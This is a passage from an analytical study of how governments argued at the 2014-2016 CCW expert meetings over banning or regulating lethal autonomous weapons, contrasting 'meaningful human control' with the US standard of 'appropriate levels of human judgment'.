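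The fourteen did not all propose the same ban. Algeria wanted to prohibit everything from acquisition and design to transfer and use. Palestine spoke of prohibiting the weapons' introduction. Ghana told the 2015 meeting that states must "proscribe" the weapons before anyone fully developed them, but the next day it supported a convention against weapons "that cannot meet the basic standards" of IHL and human rights law. This second wording would not ban an autonomous weapon that met those standards. The list is therefore better evidence that governments were moving towards a ban than that they supported an agreed text.

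### Human rights and the choice of forum

Much of the debate in Geneva was about whether a machine could follow IHL, but Latin American delegations often began with human rights law. Human rights are a recurring theme in the statements of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba and Mexico, though Croatia, Germany, Ireland and Sierra Leone also appealed to the rights to life or dignity. Chile's ambassador, Marta Maurás, summed up the question in 2015 as "not can we do it, but should we do it?" She chaired the human rights session at both the second and third meetings.

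IHL and human rights law set different conditions for killing. In war, a soldier may lawfully attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. In peacetime, human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. A machine that could reliably recognise enemy soldiers might satisfy one important rule of IHL and still be unable to tell whether a suspect is about to kill someone.

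Mexico warned in May 2014 that states could use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, so they also had to consider human rights law. At the same meeting, Amnesty International (2014) supported a prohibition that would also apply outside armed conflict and would include "less-lethal robotic weapons". The CCW's term, *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, draws attention away from such weapons.

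The right to life protects people from arbitrary killing, and Mexico thought that killing by LAWS would be arbitrary. Mexico's argument depends partly on how well machines can judge, so better technology could weaken it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, an invited speaker in 2015, added the right to a remedy, which requires that victims or their families be able to hold someone to account. Ecuador's question about responsibility for war crimes and Argentina's worry about accountability also concern the difficulty of holding someone to account. Cuba asked whether the weapons would also affect collective rights, such as self-determination.

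According to the argument from dignity, a machine that chose the right target every time would still wrong the person it killed. Costa Rica made the argument most plainly in April 2016, when it said that "machines are amoral" and "don't die", so they should not be entitled to decide whether human beings live. Cuba likewise said that machines could "in no circumstances" acceptably take such decisions.

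Canada had raised the main difficulty at the second meeting, when it asked about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved" by autonomous weapons. If the weapons did cause fewer civilian deaths, a government that refused to use them would be accepting additional deaths to keep humans in charge of the decision. Anyone who relies on the right to life would then have to reconsider. The argument from dignity could still stand, but its supporters would have to explain why the way a person is killed should matter more than the number of people who die. Wareham records no Latin American reply to Canada. The argument from dignity gives a reason for an absolute ban that the argument from the right to life does not, but governments with different moral views can reject it more easily.

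The concern with human rights explains why some of these states did not want to leave the subject to the CCW. Brazil, which had insisted from the start that the Human Rights Council remain free to act, asked the invited speakers in 2015 what role the Council should play. Mexico said that year that the possible impact on human rights meant the debate did not have to stay within the CCW. Chile instead asked that human rights remain on the CCW's agenda.

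Policing was the best reason for involving the Council. A CCW protocol on weapons of war might leave police forces free to acquire the same machines, whereas human rights law applies at all times. The Council can also adopt resolutions by majority vote, a practical advantage that the delegations do not mention in Wareham's notes. However, a resolution would not have bound states as a protocol does, so the Council could add to the CCW's work but not replace a treaty.

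### Are a duty of control and a ban the same rule?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that requiring meaningful human control and banning autonomous weapons would have the same result. If so, the differences within the region would hardly matter. Wareham (2014), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, presented a ban as the way to ensure that there is "always human control over targeting and attack decisions". A year later, Wareham described a requirement of meaningful human control as a positive obligation and a prohibition as a negative one, and concluded that "the result is the same".

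If fully autonomous weapons are defined as weapons that lack meaningful human control, then requiring such control over every attack and banning the use of those weapons imply each other, because both rules allow only attacks under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch relies on this definition when it writes that banning fully autonomous weapons "means prohibiting weapons systems that lack meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed a similar working definition to the third meeting.

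The equivalence does not hold under Cuba's definition, which describes what the machine does rather than how much control people have. A sensor-fused munition finds a vehicle to strike on its own, so a ban in Cuba's terms could cover it, although Article 36 accepted that a commander can keep control of such a weapon. Cuba probably did not intend this, since it regarded LAWS as weapons that did not yet exist. Conversely, the definition leaves out a weapon whose operator fires whenever a light comes on, because a human intervenes, even though the operator has no meaningful control over the attack.

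The two rules also apply at different stages. Control depends partly on where and for how long a weapon operates, so the same weapon may be under meaningful control during a ten-minute search of an empty stretch of sea but not during a ten-hour search of a town. A duty of control would prohibit the second use but not the manufacture of the weapon. The campaign also wanted to ban development and production, which requires states to judge a weapon before anyone has used it. A duty of control would prevent development and production only of weapons that nobody could ever use with meaningful control.

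Governments might also agree to a duty and then interpret it loosely. Jai Galliott, an invited speaker in April 2016, argued that humans can remain in meaningful control even if they are not involved in the decision to use lethal force. Under a treaty that left the phrase undefined, a state could adopt his interpretation and field the weapons that the campaign wanted to outlaw. Pakistan, which had called for a ban from the start, had already objected in 2014 to using the phrase as an alternative to a prohibition. A ban would also lead to disputes over definition, but a state could not comply with it merely by calling its existing practice "meaningful".

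In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), Article 36 asked states to start from the need for meaningful human control over individual attacks and then draw the boundaries of the necessary prohibitions. This suggests a better account of how human control relates to a ban, in which the principle gives the reason for a ban and helps determine its scope, but states still have to negotiate the ban itself.

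Equating a requirement for meaningful human control with a ban also makes it hard to count supporters. Argentina and Brazil were interested in meaningful human control throughout the meetings without asking for a ban, and Germany had ruled out acquiring LAWS without joining the call for one. By 2020 Human Rights Watch counted thirty states in favour of a ban, fifteen of them Latin American. Colombia was one of the fifteen, although according to the entry on its position, it called in April 2018 for a treaty "to retain meaningful human control over the use of force". Unless the two rules are equivalent, the list includes a state that had asked for something other than a ban.

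In 2025 Brazil told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the use of force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight". It also reaffirmed its commitment to a legally binding instrument at the CCW's annual meeting (Brazil, 2025). Mexico said that year that it was urgent to establish both prohibitions and regulations, citing the weapons' incompatibility with IHL, as it had in 2014.

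## Other states that adopted or reworked the phrase

Norway, Poland and Japan defined LAWS as weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". Croatia and Ireland used the phrase to test whether such weapons could ever be acceptable, and the Netherlands made meaningful human control a condition for deploying weapons. Switzerland doubted that "meaningful" meant anything by itself, and in 2016 it proposed a definition that did not mention control. None of these governments called for a ban at the three meetings, although Croatia and Ireland wanted to keep the option open.

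### Norway, Poland and Japan: weapons without control

Wareham reports that on the first day of the first meeting, in May 2014, Norway defined LAWS as weapons that would search for, identify and attack targets "without any meaningful human control". Norway acknowledged that such control was already limited in some existing weapons, but it counted only weapons with none as LAWS. Its main concern was whether anyone could program LAWS to operate within IHL. It also feared that the "limited human role could end with no one being responsible".

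By April 2016 Norway had changed its wording. According to Wareham's summary, it described weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without human intervention, and said that many core rules of IHL "presume presence of human judgment in the decision-making process". A sensor-fused munition fits this description because it attacks without human intervention, but it may still be under meaningful human control, in which case it would not fit Norway's 2014 definition.

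Poland first spoke on the subject in April 2015. According to Wareham, it was the first delegation to shorten the phrase to "MHC", and it asked whether governments could use the concept as a starting point for national strategies. The next day it called meaningful human control "a useful framework" for discussion, "without any prejudice to the final result".

A year later Poland wanted to define fully autonomous weapons "in terms of meaningful human control", and described significant human control as a "prerequisite". In the session on ethics it stressed "human control over the decision-making and not over the effects". This test is easier to pass than one that includes effects, because an artillery crew decides what to fire at but cannot control where every fragment lands. Article 36 went further than Poland and wanted the person in charge to know enough about a weapon's effects to predict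 them.

Japan told the third meeting that LAWS would lack meaningful human control in their critical functions, which it took to be identifying a target and deciding to attack. It was referring to force against human targets, so on that reading a weapon that attacks only missiles or radars is not a LAWS, even if humans have little or no control over it. Japan had said in 2014 that it had "no plans to develop" weapons with humans out of the loop that could commit murder. In 2016 it asked whether there was "any necessity" for fully autonomous systems, since they might escape the command and control of their military operators.

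### What the phrase gained and lost as a definition

Delegates kept returning to the question of where "automatic" and "automated" weapons end and "autonomous" ones begin. The United States saw "no clean dividing lines" in 2014, and Ireland was still asking how to tell them apart in 2016. Defining LAWS by the absence of control avoided this question, because the definition concerned what people can do with a weapon, not how sophisticated its software is. It also left out air-defence systems whose operators keep control, so a government could accept it without condemning its own arsenal.

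The NGO Article 36 predicted in its *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’* (2015) that it would be "very difficult to show that meaningful human control can be ensured" over fully autonomous systems, a claim that governments could test or dispute. A year later, Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed defining LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy "operating without meaningful human control". Under that definition, LAWS lack such control simply because of how the term is defined, so saying that they lack it no longer tells a government anything about a particular machine.

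Defining LAWS as uncontrolled has a more serious effect on a rule. "States must keep LAWS under meaningful human control" makes sense if LAWS are machines that select and attack targets. If LAWS are uncontrolled by definition, no weapon can comply with the rule and still be a LAWS. Governments can then ban or permit the whole class, but they can't regulate weapons within it. This suited campaigners who wanted a ban, but Norway, Poland and Japan had not asked for one.

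The weapons that most need regulating would fall just outside the definition. People have some control over them, and the difficulty is deciding how much is enough. Norway had pointed to weapons of this kind in 2014, but under its own definition they were not LAWS, so a meeting on LAWS had no obvious reason to discuss them. Governments could agree that uncontrolled weapons were unacceptable and that nobody had any, and then carry on as before. Egypt, which supported a ban, noticed this problem in April 2016 and asked why it was difficult to ban LAWS if everyone agreed that they did not exist. It also asked why some states had national policies on weapons they did not have.

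A reviewer would also struggle to classify some weapons, because the same weapon may be under control in one place and not in another. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who addressed the second meeting, thought it should be possible to tell from software or hardware whether it allows for meaningful human control. Such an inspection could identify designs that make control impossible, but it could not prevent careless use of the others.

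The alternative is to define the weapons by what they do and to put the requirement for human control in the rules that govern them. The ICRC (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets "without further human intervention". It treats the loss of human control as a concern these weapons raise, and calls for both prohibitions and restrictions. A weapon can meet this definition and still be lawful within limits.

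The Czech Republic had suggested a similar division in 2014. It could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, but not on defence against aircraft. The proposal treats both as uses of autonomy, only one of which might be banned.

Governments were arguing about definitions unusually early. A Human Rights Watch (2016) speaker who had taken part in seven weapons negotiations said that states almost always agree on definitions last, because these "determine what is captured in a treaty and what is not". A delegation that proposed a definition in 2016 was therefore also taking a position on what a treaty might cover.

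### Croatia and Ireland: a test of acceptability

Croatia's wording in 2014 is uncertain. Wareham lists it among the states that stressed meaningful human control, but her summary of its closing statement contains only "human control". In April 2015 Croatia used the full phrase, saying that since some were already calling for a moratorium, a treaty ban on weapons that lacked meaningful human control "should not be something unthinkable". It was using the phrase to define which weapons a treaty might prohibit, without saying whether these would include every autonomous weapon. On the last day it asked delegates not to lose sight of a future legally binding instrument. Croatia was closer to the campaign's position than Germany was, but its wording was careful and it did not propose negotiations.

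Ireland said from the start that control had to be effective and not just nominal. In April 2015 it called the concept of meaningful human control "critical" to the debate. It thought the decisive questions might be whether LAWS were "acceptable under the principles of humanity, and if so, under what conditions". Answering no to the first question would naturally lead to a ban, and answering yes would lead to regulation of those conditions. Ireland took neither position, but reminded delegates that the CCW exists to regulate or ban weapons whose effects "trouble the conscience of humanity".

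In 2016 Ireland suggested defining autonomous weapons in general and then using that definition "as a basis to address LAWS or FAWS or other subsets" (FAWS are fully autonomous weapons systems). This order fits Ireland's test, since states would first agree on the range of weapons and then ask which were acceptable.

Both countries belong to the European Union, whose parliament had gone further. In 2014 it called on member states to ban fully autonomous weapons that carry out strikes "without human intervention", according to *Keeping Control* (2021), a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the campaign.

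### Sweden, South Africa, South Korea and Sierra Leone

Wareham lists Sweden, South Africa and South Korea among the states that showed interest in meaningful human control in April 2015, but her summaries of their statements contain little about the phrase. Sweden said in 2014 that "humans should never be out-of-the-loop", and in both 2014 and 2015 it insisted that humans must continue to make targeting decisions. In 2015 it added that it might not yet be possible to judge in general whether LAWS are lawful, because their definition and even their existence were uncertain.

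South Africa told the first meeting that the deployment of autonomous weapons was "only a matter of time", and expected them to make it harder to attribute responsibility for violations.

South Korea worried in 2014 that the talks might restrict robots for peaceful purposes, and announced that it was working on an "ethics charter" for robotics. Although it was interested in the phrase "meaningful human control", it said in 2015 that states needed common understandings before any ban and that a prompt decision would be premature.

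Sierra Leone asked in 2015 how to keep a human in the loop, but it is not on the list. In April 2016 it opposed deploying LAWS "unless we are absolutely sure" that they would operate reliably and comply with international law, and said that Christof Heyns's call for a moratorium "makes a lot of sense".

Sierra Leone also had a reason to include existing weapons in the talks. According to Acheson's *Seeking action on autonomous weapons* (2016), the country observed that adding autonomy to existing systems could turn them into fully autonomous ones. A discussion limited to future weapons would miss that gradual change.

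### The Netherlands: a national rule but no moratorium

The Netherlands approached the phrase through its weapons reviews. In 2014 it described a committee of experts that considers the ethical, technical, social and political aspects of new weapons as well as the legal ones. It thought LAWS were "probably" not inherently illegal and that predictability was the key, and it asked how international law could recognise meaningful human control. In 2015 it pointed out that many reviews already considered how predictable a weapon was under human control, and it put the concept first among three subjects for a Group of Governmental Experts.

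On 11 April 2016 the Netherlands announced a new national policy. According to Wareham, the Netherlands did not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium. It promised to review the policy in five years.

Acheson, writing the next day, described the same policy as opposition to weapons "without human control", omitting the word "meaningful". Other evidence favours the longer phrase. On 13 April the Netherlands proposed a guide to best practices, and one of its examples was "meaningful human control with respect to the deployment of autonomous weapons".

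The Dutch policy applied to deployment, whereas a moratorium, as Acheson explains, would have applied to the development of specific technologies. The Netherlands thus reserved the right to develop a weapon and decide later whether its forces could keep control of it. A good argument for this is that control depends partly on the circumstances of use. But a government that has paid for a weapon also has a reason to judge its control meaningful. The Netherlands considered existing IHL sufficient, so it saw no need for a new international rule to guard against that incentive.

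The Dutch rule covered more weapons than the Dutch definition of LAWS. On 12 April the Netherlands described LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement or control, and said that they did not exist. A weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a light comes on has human involvement, so it falls outside this definition. It still lacks meaningful human control, so under the policy the Netherlands would not deploy it. Because the Dutch definition left out the word "meaningful", the rule requiring meaningful human control could still apply to existing weapons.

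### Switzerland: from the adjective to the task

At the first meeting Switzerland said that "none of us" wanted machines to decide who lives and dies on the battlefield. It asked what could constitute meaningful human control and whether LAWS could ever make the qualitative judgments that IHL requires. But it found the legal basis for dealing with the weapons "quite solid" and called IHL a "non-negotiable starting point". In the closing session it introduced its own adjective, describing a broad consensus that no weapon should be without some "genuine form of human control".

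Wareham reports that a year later it said words such as "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves". It called meaningful human control "an ethical not legal issue" and thought that delegates should tie any discussion of the concept to a specific goal.

Switzerland's complaint was more precise than France's, which was that the notion was too vague. Calling control "effective" means that it is good enough for some purpose, and different purposes may require different amounts of control. Enough control to keep a weapon from hitting civilians may not be enough to establish who is to blame when it does hit them, and neither amount may satisfy someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to kill a person. Article 36 wanted states to define the control they had in mind, whichever adjective they chose, whereas Switzerland wanted them to settle its purpose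 first.

#### How the "compliance-based" approach works

Switzerland chose compliance with IHL as the purpose. In a working paper for the third meeting, on a "compliance-based approach" to LAWS, it described these weapons as "weapons systems that are capable of carrying out tasks governed by IHL". They would wholly or partly replace the person using force, especially in the targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces find, identify and attack a target. The definition does not include human control.

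Swiss statements from the three meetings show most of the reasoning behind the Swiss approach, which starts with the law that already applies. According to Acheson (2016), in *Laws for LAWS*, the Swiss paper named IHL and human rights law as applying to the weapons' development and use, and international criminal law as applying to individual responsibility.

The next step in applying the Swiss definition is to identify the tasks that IHL governs. These include checking that a target is military and calling off an attack when civilians appear, but not refuelling. Chris Jenks, an invited speaker, had asked the same meeting what was worrying about weapons apart from selecting and engaging targets, and gave self-fuelling, navigation and diagnostics as examples of other functions. The Swiss definition largely excludes these functions.

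The next question is whether the machine replaces a person, even partially, in any of the governed tasks. The weapon need not be lethal. Switzerland noted that armed forces also use force against property, and asked whether the word "lethal" was necessary.

A weapon can fall under the definition and still be lawful, but a state has to find out whether it will perform its task as the law requires. In 2015 Switzerland said that states should test an autonomous weapon to make sure that it acts predictably, as designed and in compliance with IHL, and should not field it if it fails. In 2016 Switzerland considered it premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems, a step it left for governments to take later.

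The sensor-fused munition, for example, falls under the Swiss definition because it partly replaces a human in targeting. The commander chooses the area, and the munition chooses the vehicle. Distinction then requires someone to ask whether a bus could match the heat profile, and precautions require someone to ask what happens if civilians drive into the area after launch. The answers may be satisfactory for an empty desert but not for a town. Human control here takes the form of specific limits on the profile, the area and the time. Under Norway's 2014 definition, by contrast, delegates would have had to agree on whether the commander's control was meaningful before they knew whether the munition was a LAWS.

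Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 3* noted that the Swiss definition created a broad category that might include existing systems. That breadth made it a poor basis for a ban, since few governments would prohibit every weapon that takes over part of a targeting task. Switzerland accepted this. It wanted a "purpose-oriented working definition that corresponds to where we are in this debate", and said a ban would be premature.

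#### What the approach leaves out

A machine that followed IHL perfectly would pass the Swiss test even if no human had any control over it. This would not satisfy someone who objects to machines making life-and-death decisions. Acheson argued that these moral problems were as important as the legal ones. Switzerland had called meaningful human control an ethical issue in 2015, which implied that the moral and legal problems were separate. By choosing legal compliance as its goal, it set the ethical issue aside.

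The test also depends on the existing law being complete. The Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus objected to a later version of the paper, arguing that IHL dates from a time when artificial intelligence was science fiction and does not cover a "killer robot gone rogue". The duties of distinction and precaution also apply to new weapons, so the objection does not show that IHL leaves such weapons unregulated. The objection is stronger on responsibility, because a state may field a weapon in good faith and then be unable to predict or explain what it does.

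#### New Zealand, Canada and Russia

New Zealand endorsed the call for compliance-based approaches. It held that states must retain human control over the critical functions "whether it is understood as meaningful, appropriate or effective", without favouring any of the three adjectives. It considered the most relevant aspects of autonomy to be the selection, engagement and tracking of a target, which are tasks in the targeting cycle. New Zealand said it was still studying the proposed definition. It later asked whether states had the technical knowledge to analyse a breach of IHL, which any compliance-based method requires.

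Canada based its position more on its view of the law. In 2014 it had not fully developed a position and wanted to discuss what meaningful human control meant, but it already considered IHL sufficient for the time being. It said it would help to regulate the weapons if discussion showed a "compelling need". In April 2016 it did not believe a ban was "the best approach now". It described weapons reviews as "extremely important" and said they underscored the "value and utility" of the Swiss approach, which gave those reviews a central role and required no decision on a ban. Acheson records, however, that Canada recognised that autonomous weapons would be hard to test in such a review.

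Russia declined to offer a definition of its own. It asked what meaningful human control meant and what constituted lethality, and recommended that delegates discuss the "interesting" Swiss definition. The Swiss definition relied on neither term, which probably made it easier for Russia to recommend. Russia did not say that it accepted the definition, and recommending further discussion did not commit it to any position.

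#### Later positions

The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on weapons reviews to the Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, as Reaching Critical Will's list of documents shows. The Swiss government rejected a ban that year and still preferred a political declaration in 2019, according to Swissinfo's *Poll*. Switzerland (2024) later supported negotiating an international instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, aimed mainly at systems that would not comply with international law.

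## The United States and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States did not endorse "meaningful human control" at any of the three Geneva meetings. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. US delegates argued that people exercise judgment when they design, test, buy and deploy a weapon, and that the word "control" covered too little of this. They also said that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. They proposed only one outcome for the CCW, a non-binding document on best practices for weapons reviews.

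### How the objection developed

On the first day of the May 2014 meeting, the United States told delegates that "weapons systems don't make decisions", according to Wareham. In this view, people set the criteria, and the machine carries out their decision by comparing what it detects with those criteria. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, had just made a similar point in a talk there.

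Many governments had said that machines must not decide who lives and who dies. As the United States described it, machines do not make that decision, so what matters is how well people choose the criteria and where they let the machine apply them. This description fits a sensor-fused munition, which looks for a heat profile that someone has chosen. It fits a learning system less well, because the designers may not know in advance what will lead it to attack. Ireland raised this problem in 2015, when it asked whether what a weapon learned could have unintended consequences.

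The United States also objected in 2014 that "meaningful human control" missed much of the human activity in developing and using a weapon. Wareham judged that, by the last day, only the United States and India seemed hesitant to endorse the idea.

In April 2015 the United States added that the phrase "meaningful human control" could be ambiguous, or that governments might read it too narrowly. Wareham does not record an example of a narrow reading, but the most likely one is that only control at the moment of attack counts. A weapon would then fall short whenever nobody had approved the particular target, however carefully people had designed, tested and deployed it. The United States thought it more useful to talk about human judgment, which it said was necessary at every stage of development, acquisition and use. Israel reasoned similarly at that session.

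A year later, on 11 April 2016, Michael Meier gave the US opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016). He said that many delegations and experts found "meaningful human control" to be "subjective and thus difficult to understand", and that the United States shared their concern. He argued that "appropriate levels of human judgment" was more useful because the relationship between human and machine "extends throughout the development and employment of a system". Wareham reports that the next day the delegation submitted three pages on what the phrase meant and how people could exercise such judgment over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including potential LAWS.

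The United States first criticized "meaningful human control" for what it omitted and later for being unclear, but its reason for preferring "judgment" stayed the same. That reason supports replacing "control" with "judgment", which more naturally covers the work of engineers, testers and lawyers, but it does little to support replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate". "Appropriate" is as subjective as "meaningful", and Switzerland had listed both among words with no meaning by themselves. The compromise that ended the 2016 meeting kept "appropriate" but replaced "judgment" with "involvement".

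### What Directive 3000.09 required

Few states had written guidelines on autonomy in weapons at the time. The CNAS working paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) called the United States "a notable exception".

Meier (2015) told delegates in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the directive had three main parts. It required senior officials to approve proposals for autonomous weapons, it set technical criteria for the weapons, and it made particular people in the Department responsible for overseeing development. These requirements added to the ordinary rules for acquiring weapons. They were meant to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, and to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

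In 2014, US delegates gave rigorous testing and an "abort kill switch" as examples of the safeguards. The switch would let a weapon destroy itself or hold its fire in unexpected conditions. In 2015 they added protection against tampering and described the whole policy as a minimum. They also acknowledged that others might take less care, warning in 2014 that rapid advances would allow an unethical person to mount a weapon on a "rumba" (presumably a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner) in a garage.

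The policy gave standing permission for only a few lethal autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. Delegation (2015), a human-supervised weapon could intercept attacks that left very little time to respond or came in overwhelming numbers, but only to defend a base with people in it or from on board a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft. It could not select humans as targets. Lethal autonomous weapons outside these limits needed approval at a higher level.

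Approval was still possible, however. The United States said in both 2015 and 2016 that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. Wareham noted in 2015 that only the United States and Israel had explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom each said they had no plans ever to acquire them.

The delegation did not always use its terms consistently. In 2015 it described the defensive systems that its policy permitted as "human-supervised lethal autonomous weapons". A year later Meier told delegates that the term "lethal autonomous weapons" did not cover homing torpedoes, remotely piloted aircraft, or existing air and missile defences such as the land-based Patriot and the ship-based Aegis. The Department's policy therefore seems to have used the term more broadly than the delegation wanted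 the CCW to. Keeping existing weapons out of the talks protected them from any new rule, but it also removed the best examples of "appropriate" judgment in practice.

The definition of LAWS caused similar confusion. Reaching Critical Will reported that the United States defined LAWS as weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", but whose design allows appropriate levels of human judgment. If both halves belong to the definition, every LAWS allows appropriate judgment by definition. This is the reverse of Norway's 2014 definition, under which no LAWS could be under meaningful control. Meier's account makes better sense because, in it, the directive has to secure human judgment, so a weapon can fail to allow enough of it.

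### What "appropriate" depended on

The United States did not present a fixed minimum of human judgment for every weapon. "Context and specific intended use matter," its delegation said in April 2015, and moral questions had to concern "a particular weapon for a particular use in a particular context". The delegation said autonomy could help in search and rescue or in defence against unmanned weapons, where nobody contemplates lethal force, whereas border and crowd control would bring in human rights law and national law. The United States still held this position in 2020, when its *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* stated that what IHL requires "often depends on how weapons or tools are being used".

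Across the three meetings, US delegates described human judgment at four stages:

- In design, people choose the criteria by which the weapon recognises a target, and decide what it should do when something unexpected happens.
- In testing, they check that the hardware and software behave as intended.
- In the review before purchase, lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use would cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that a specific rule prohibits. They can also attach conditions, such as special training or rules of engagement.
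- In command, an officer weighs many factors and decides whether to use this weapon in this place.

The list omits a fifth stage, in which a person looks at the actual target and approves the strike. The American phrase could require this stage for some weapons and in some places, but did not require it everywhere.

Reaching Critical Will complained, fairly, that it was unclear how much human judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed. The directive dealt with this by naming the senior officials who would decide, which works inside one ministry because they can refuse a weapon. If states used the same words in an agreement, there would be no such officials, and each government would decide for itself what was appropriate.

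### Control and judgment in a hypothetical case

Judgment is an assessment of what to do, while control is the ability to affect what happens, so a person can have one without the other. In Article 36's example, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on can stop an attack but has no basis for judging it. A commander who carefully decides to launch a weapon and then loses contact with it has exercised judgment but can no longer change the result. By 2018, most governments in the CCW talks spoke of "control" and only a few of "judgment" or "intervention", according to Human Rights Watch (2018).

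An example shows where the two standards differ. Suppose a commander sends a munition with one warhead to spend two hours searching an area for enemy radars. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored list of enemy types and dives at the first match. The area contains three enemy radars, all mounted on lorries, and a town in one corner.

#### What control over each individual attack would demand

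To meet the duty of control that Boillot had proposed on behalf of Article 36, the commander must first decide what counts as the attack. Article 36 accepted that a person need not choose the exact object, so the whole search might count as one attack if the commander can foresee what the munition could hit. To foresee that, the commander must know whether any civilian radar, such as one at an airport, could match the list, and who will be near the enemy radars wherever those radars move in the next two hours.

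This becomes harder as time passes, because a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres from its last known position after fifteen minutes and 80 kilometres away after two hours. The commander may therefore have to shorten the search, leave out the town, or keep a radio link so that someone can call the munition off. In its *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), Norway similarly said that some highly automatic weapons work within such tight limits of space and time "that meaningful human control is ensured". Wareham's summary omits this point and reports that Norway called control over existing weapons "limited".

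Human Rights Watch and IHRC set a stricter test. They wanted humans to control both target selection and the attack itself, and to do so for individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". They expected a commander or operator to choose when the weapon fires on a target. With an anti-radar munition, someone would have to see which radar it had found and approve the strike, so it could not attack if the enemy jammed its link to the operator.

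#### What appropriate levels of judgment would demand

The American standard would apply long before the launch. Engineers would have to choose the list of signals carefully and decide what the munition does if a signal stops or matches two types at once. Testers would have to measure how often it confuses an airport radar with a military one. Lawyers might approve it only for use away from towns. If the Department classed it as an autonomous weapon rather than a homing munition, it would also need approval from senior officials, because it searches for targets rather than defending a base or ship.

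The commander would then consider the area, the latest intelligence and the munition's known faults, and decide whether to launch. Over open sea with no civilian ships nearby, the commander might reasonably send it for the full two hours with no further human involvement. Near the town, appropriate judgment might require the same short search or radio link as Article 36's standard. A careful commander would often make the same decision under either standard.

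The three standards lead to different results when the situation changes. Suppose that after ninety minutes the enemy parks a radar in the courtyard of a clinic. Under the stricter test, an operator sees the clinic and refuses the strike. Under Article 36's version, the commander should have foreseen that a lorry could reach the town and should have limited the search or kept a way to stop it. Under the American version, the answer depends on what "appropriate" meant for this mission. IHL still forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, and the United States accepted that any use of LAWS must comply with it. But the American phrase does not always require a link to the weapon, so a commander could satisfy it and still be unable to prevent the strike.

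### Can judgment in advance amount to control?

Critics such as ICRAC doubted that a decision at launch could count as a human decision about what happens later. Human Rights Watch and IHRC were concerned with legal responsibility. If the munition strikes the clinic unlawfully, they would say the commander is not directly liable, because the weapon acted independently. They would say the commander is in most cases not indirectly liable either, because the commander could not have prevented the strike.

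In 2014 the United States said that weapons remain tools and that humans are responsible for deciding when and where to deploy them. It could also foresee someone using an autonomous weapon in a way that amounted to a criminal attack. On this view, a commander who sends a munition over a crowded town without caring what it hits is guilty because of that choice, even though a machine picked the radar it attacked.

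This covers reckless commanders, but if a careful commander's munition fails in a way that nobody predicted, perhaps no individual has committed a crime. The same is already true of some accidents with ordinary weapons, as Australia hinted in 2014 when it asked about a guided weapon that unexpectedly misses its target. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more frequent, and more serious if one fault affects many attacks.

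Another answer was that a machine can react to late changes when a human cannot. The United States suggested that a weapon that could deactivate itself at the last moment might reduce injuries, including when its operators had lost contact with it. This is a good reply to the claim that judgment in advance can't account for later events. Its value depends on what the designers foresaw and what the sensors can detect. A munition that detects only radar signals would stop if the signal stopped, but it would not detect a clinic.

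Horowitz and Scharre gave an example that supports part of the American position. A fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile to its target. Horowitz and Scharre regarded this as meaningful human control. If they are right, people can keep control without seeing the target or steering the weapon. But the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft, whereas the commander in the radar example has chosen only a type of target and an area, so the example does not settle whether the commander has meaningful control.

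They also proposed three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

The third component covers much of what the United States said the phrase left out. Richard Moyes of Article 36 also included predictable, reliable technology among the elements he presented to delegates in April 2016. The complaint that "meaningful human control" ignored development was therefore a reasonable criticism of the phrase alone but a weak one of these fuller versions. Horowitz and Scharre agreed with the United States that leaving the phrase undefined was dangerous, and warned that it could become an "empty platitude".

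The remaining dispute was whether good design and testing can make up for a commander's ignorance of the particular target. They largely can when a munition briefly searches an empty sea, where there is little else to know, but not when it searches around a town for two hours, because the commander lacks information about where people will be, which testing the munition cannot provide. A government applying the American phrase can reach the right answer in both cases, but a less careful government could still call its judgment appropriate in the case of the town.

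### The argument that autonomy could save civilians

The United States presented autonomy as a possible benefit as well as a risk. In 2014 it said that autonomy could make weapons more accurate, and that defensive systems protected both soldiers and civilians from attacks that came with little warning. It then took up a question from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had addressed the meeting: if such weapons can reduce civilian casualties, how does that affect the ethical assessment?

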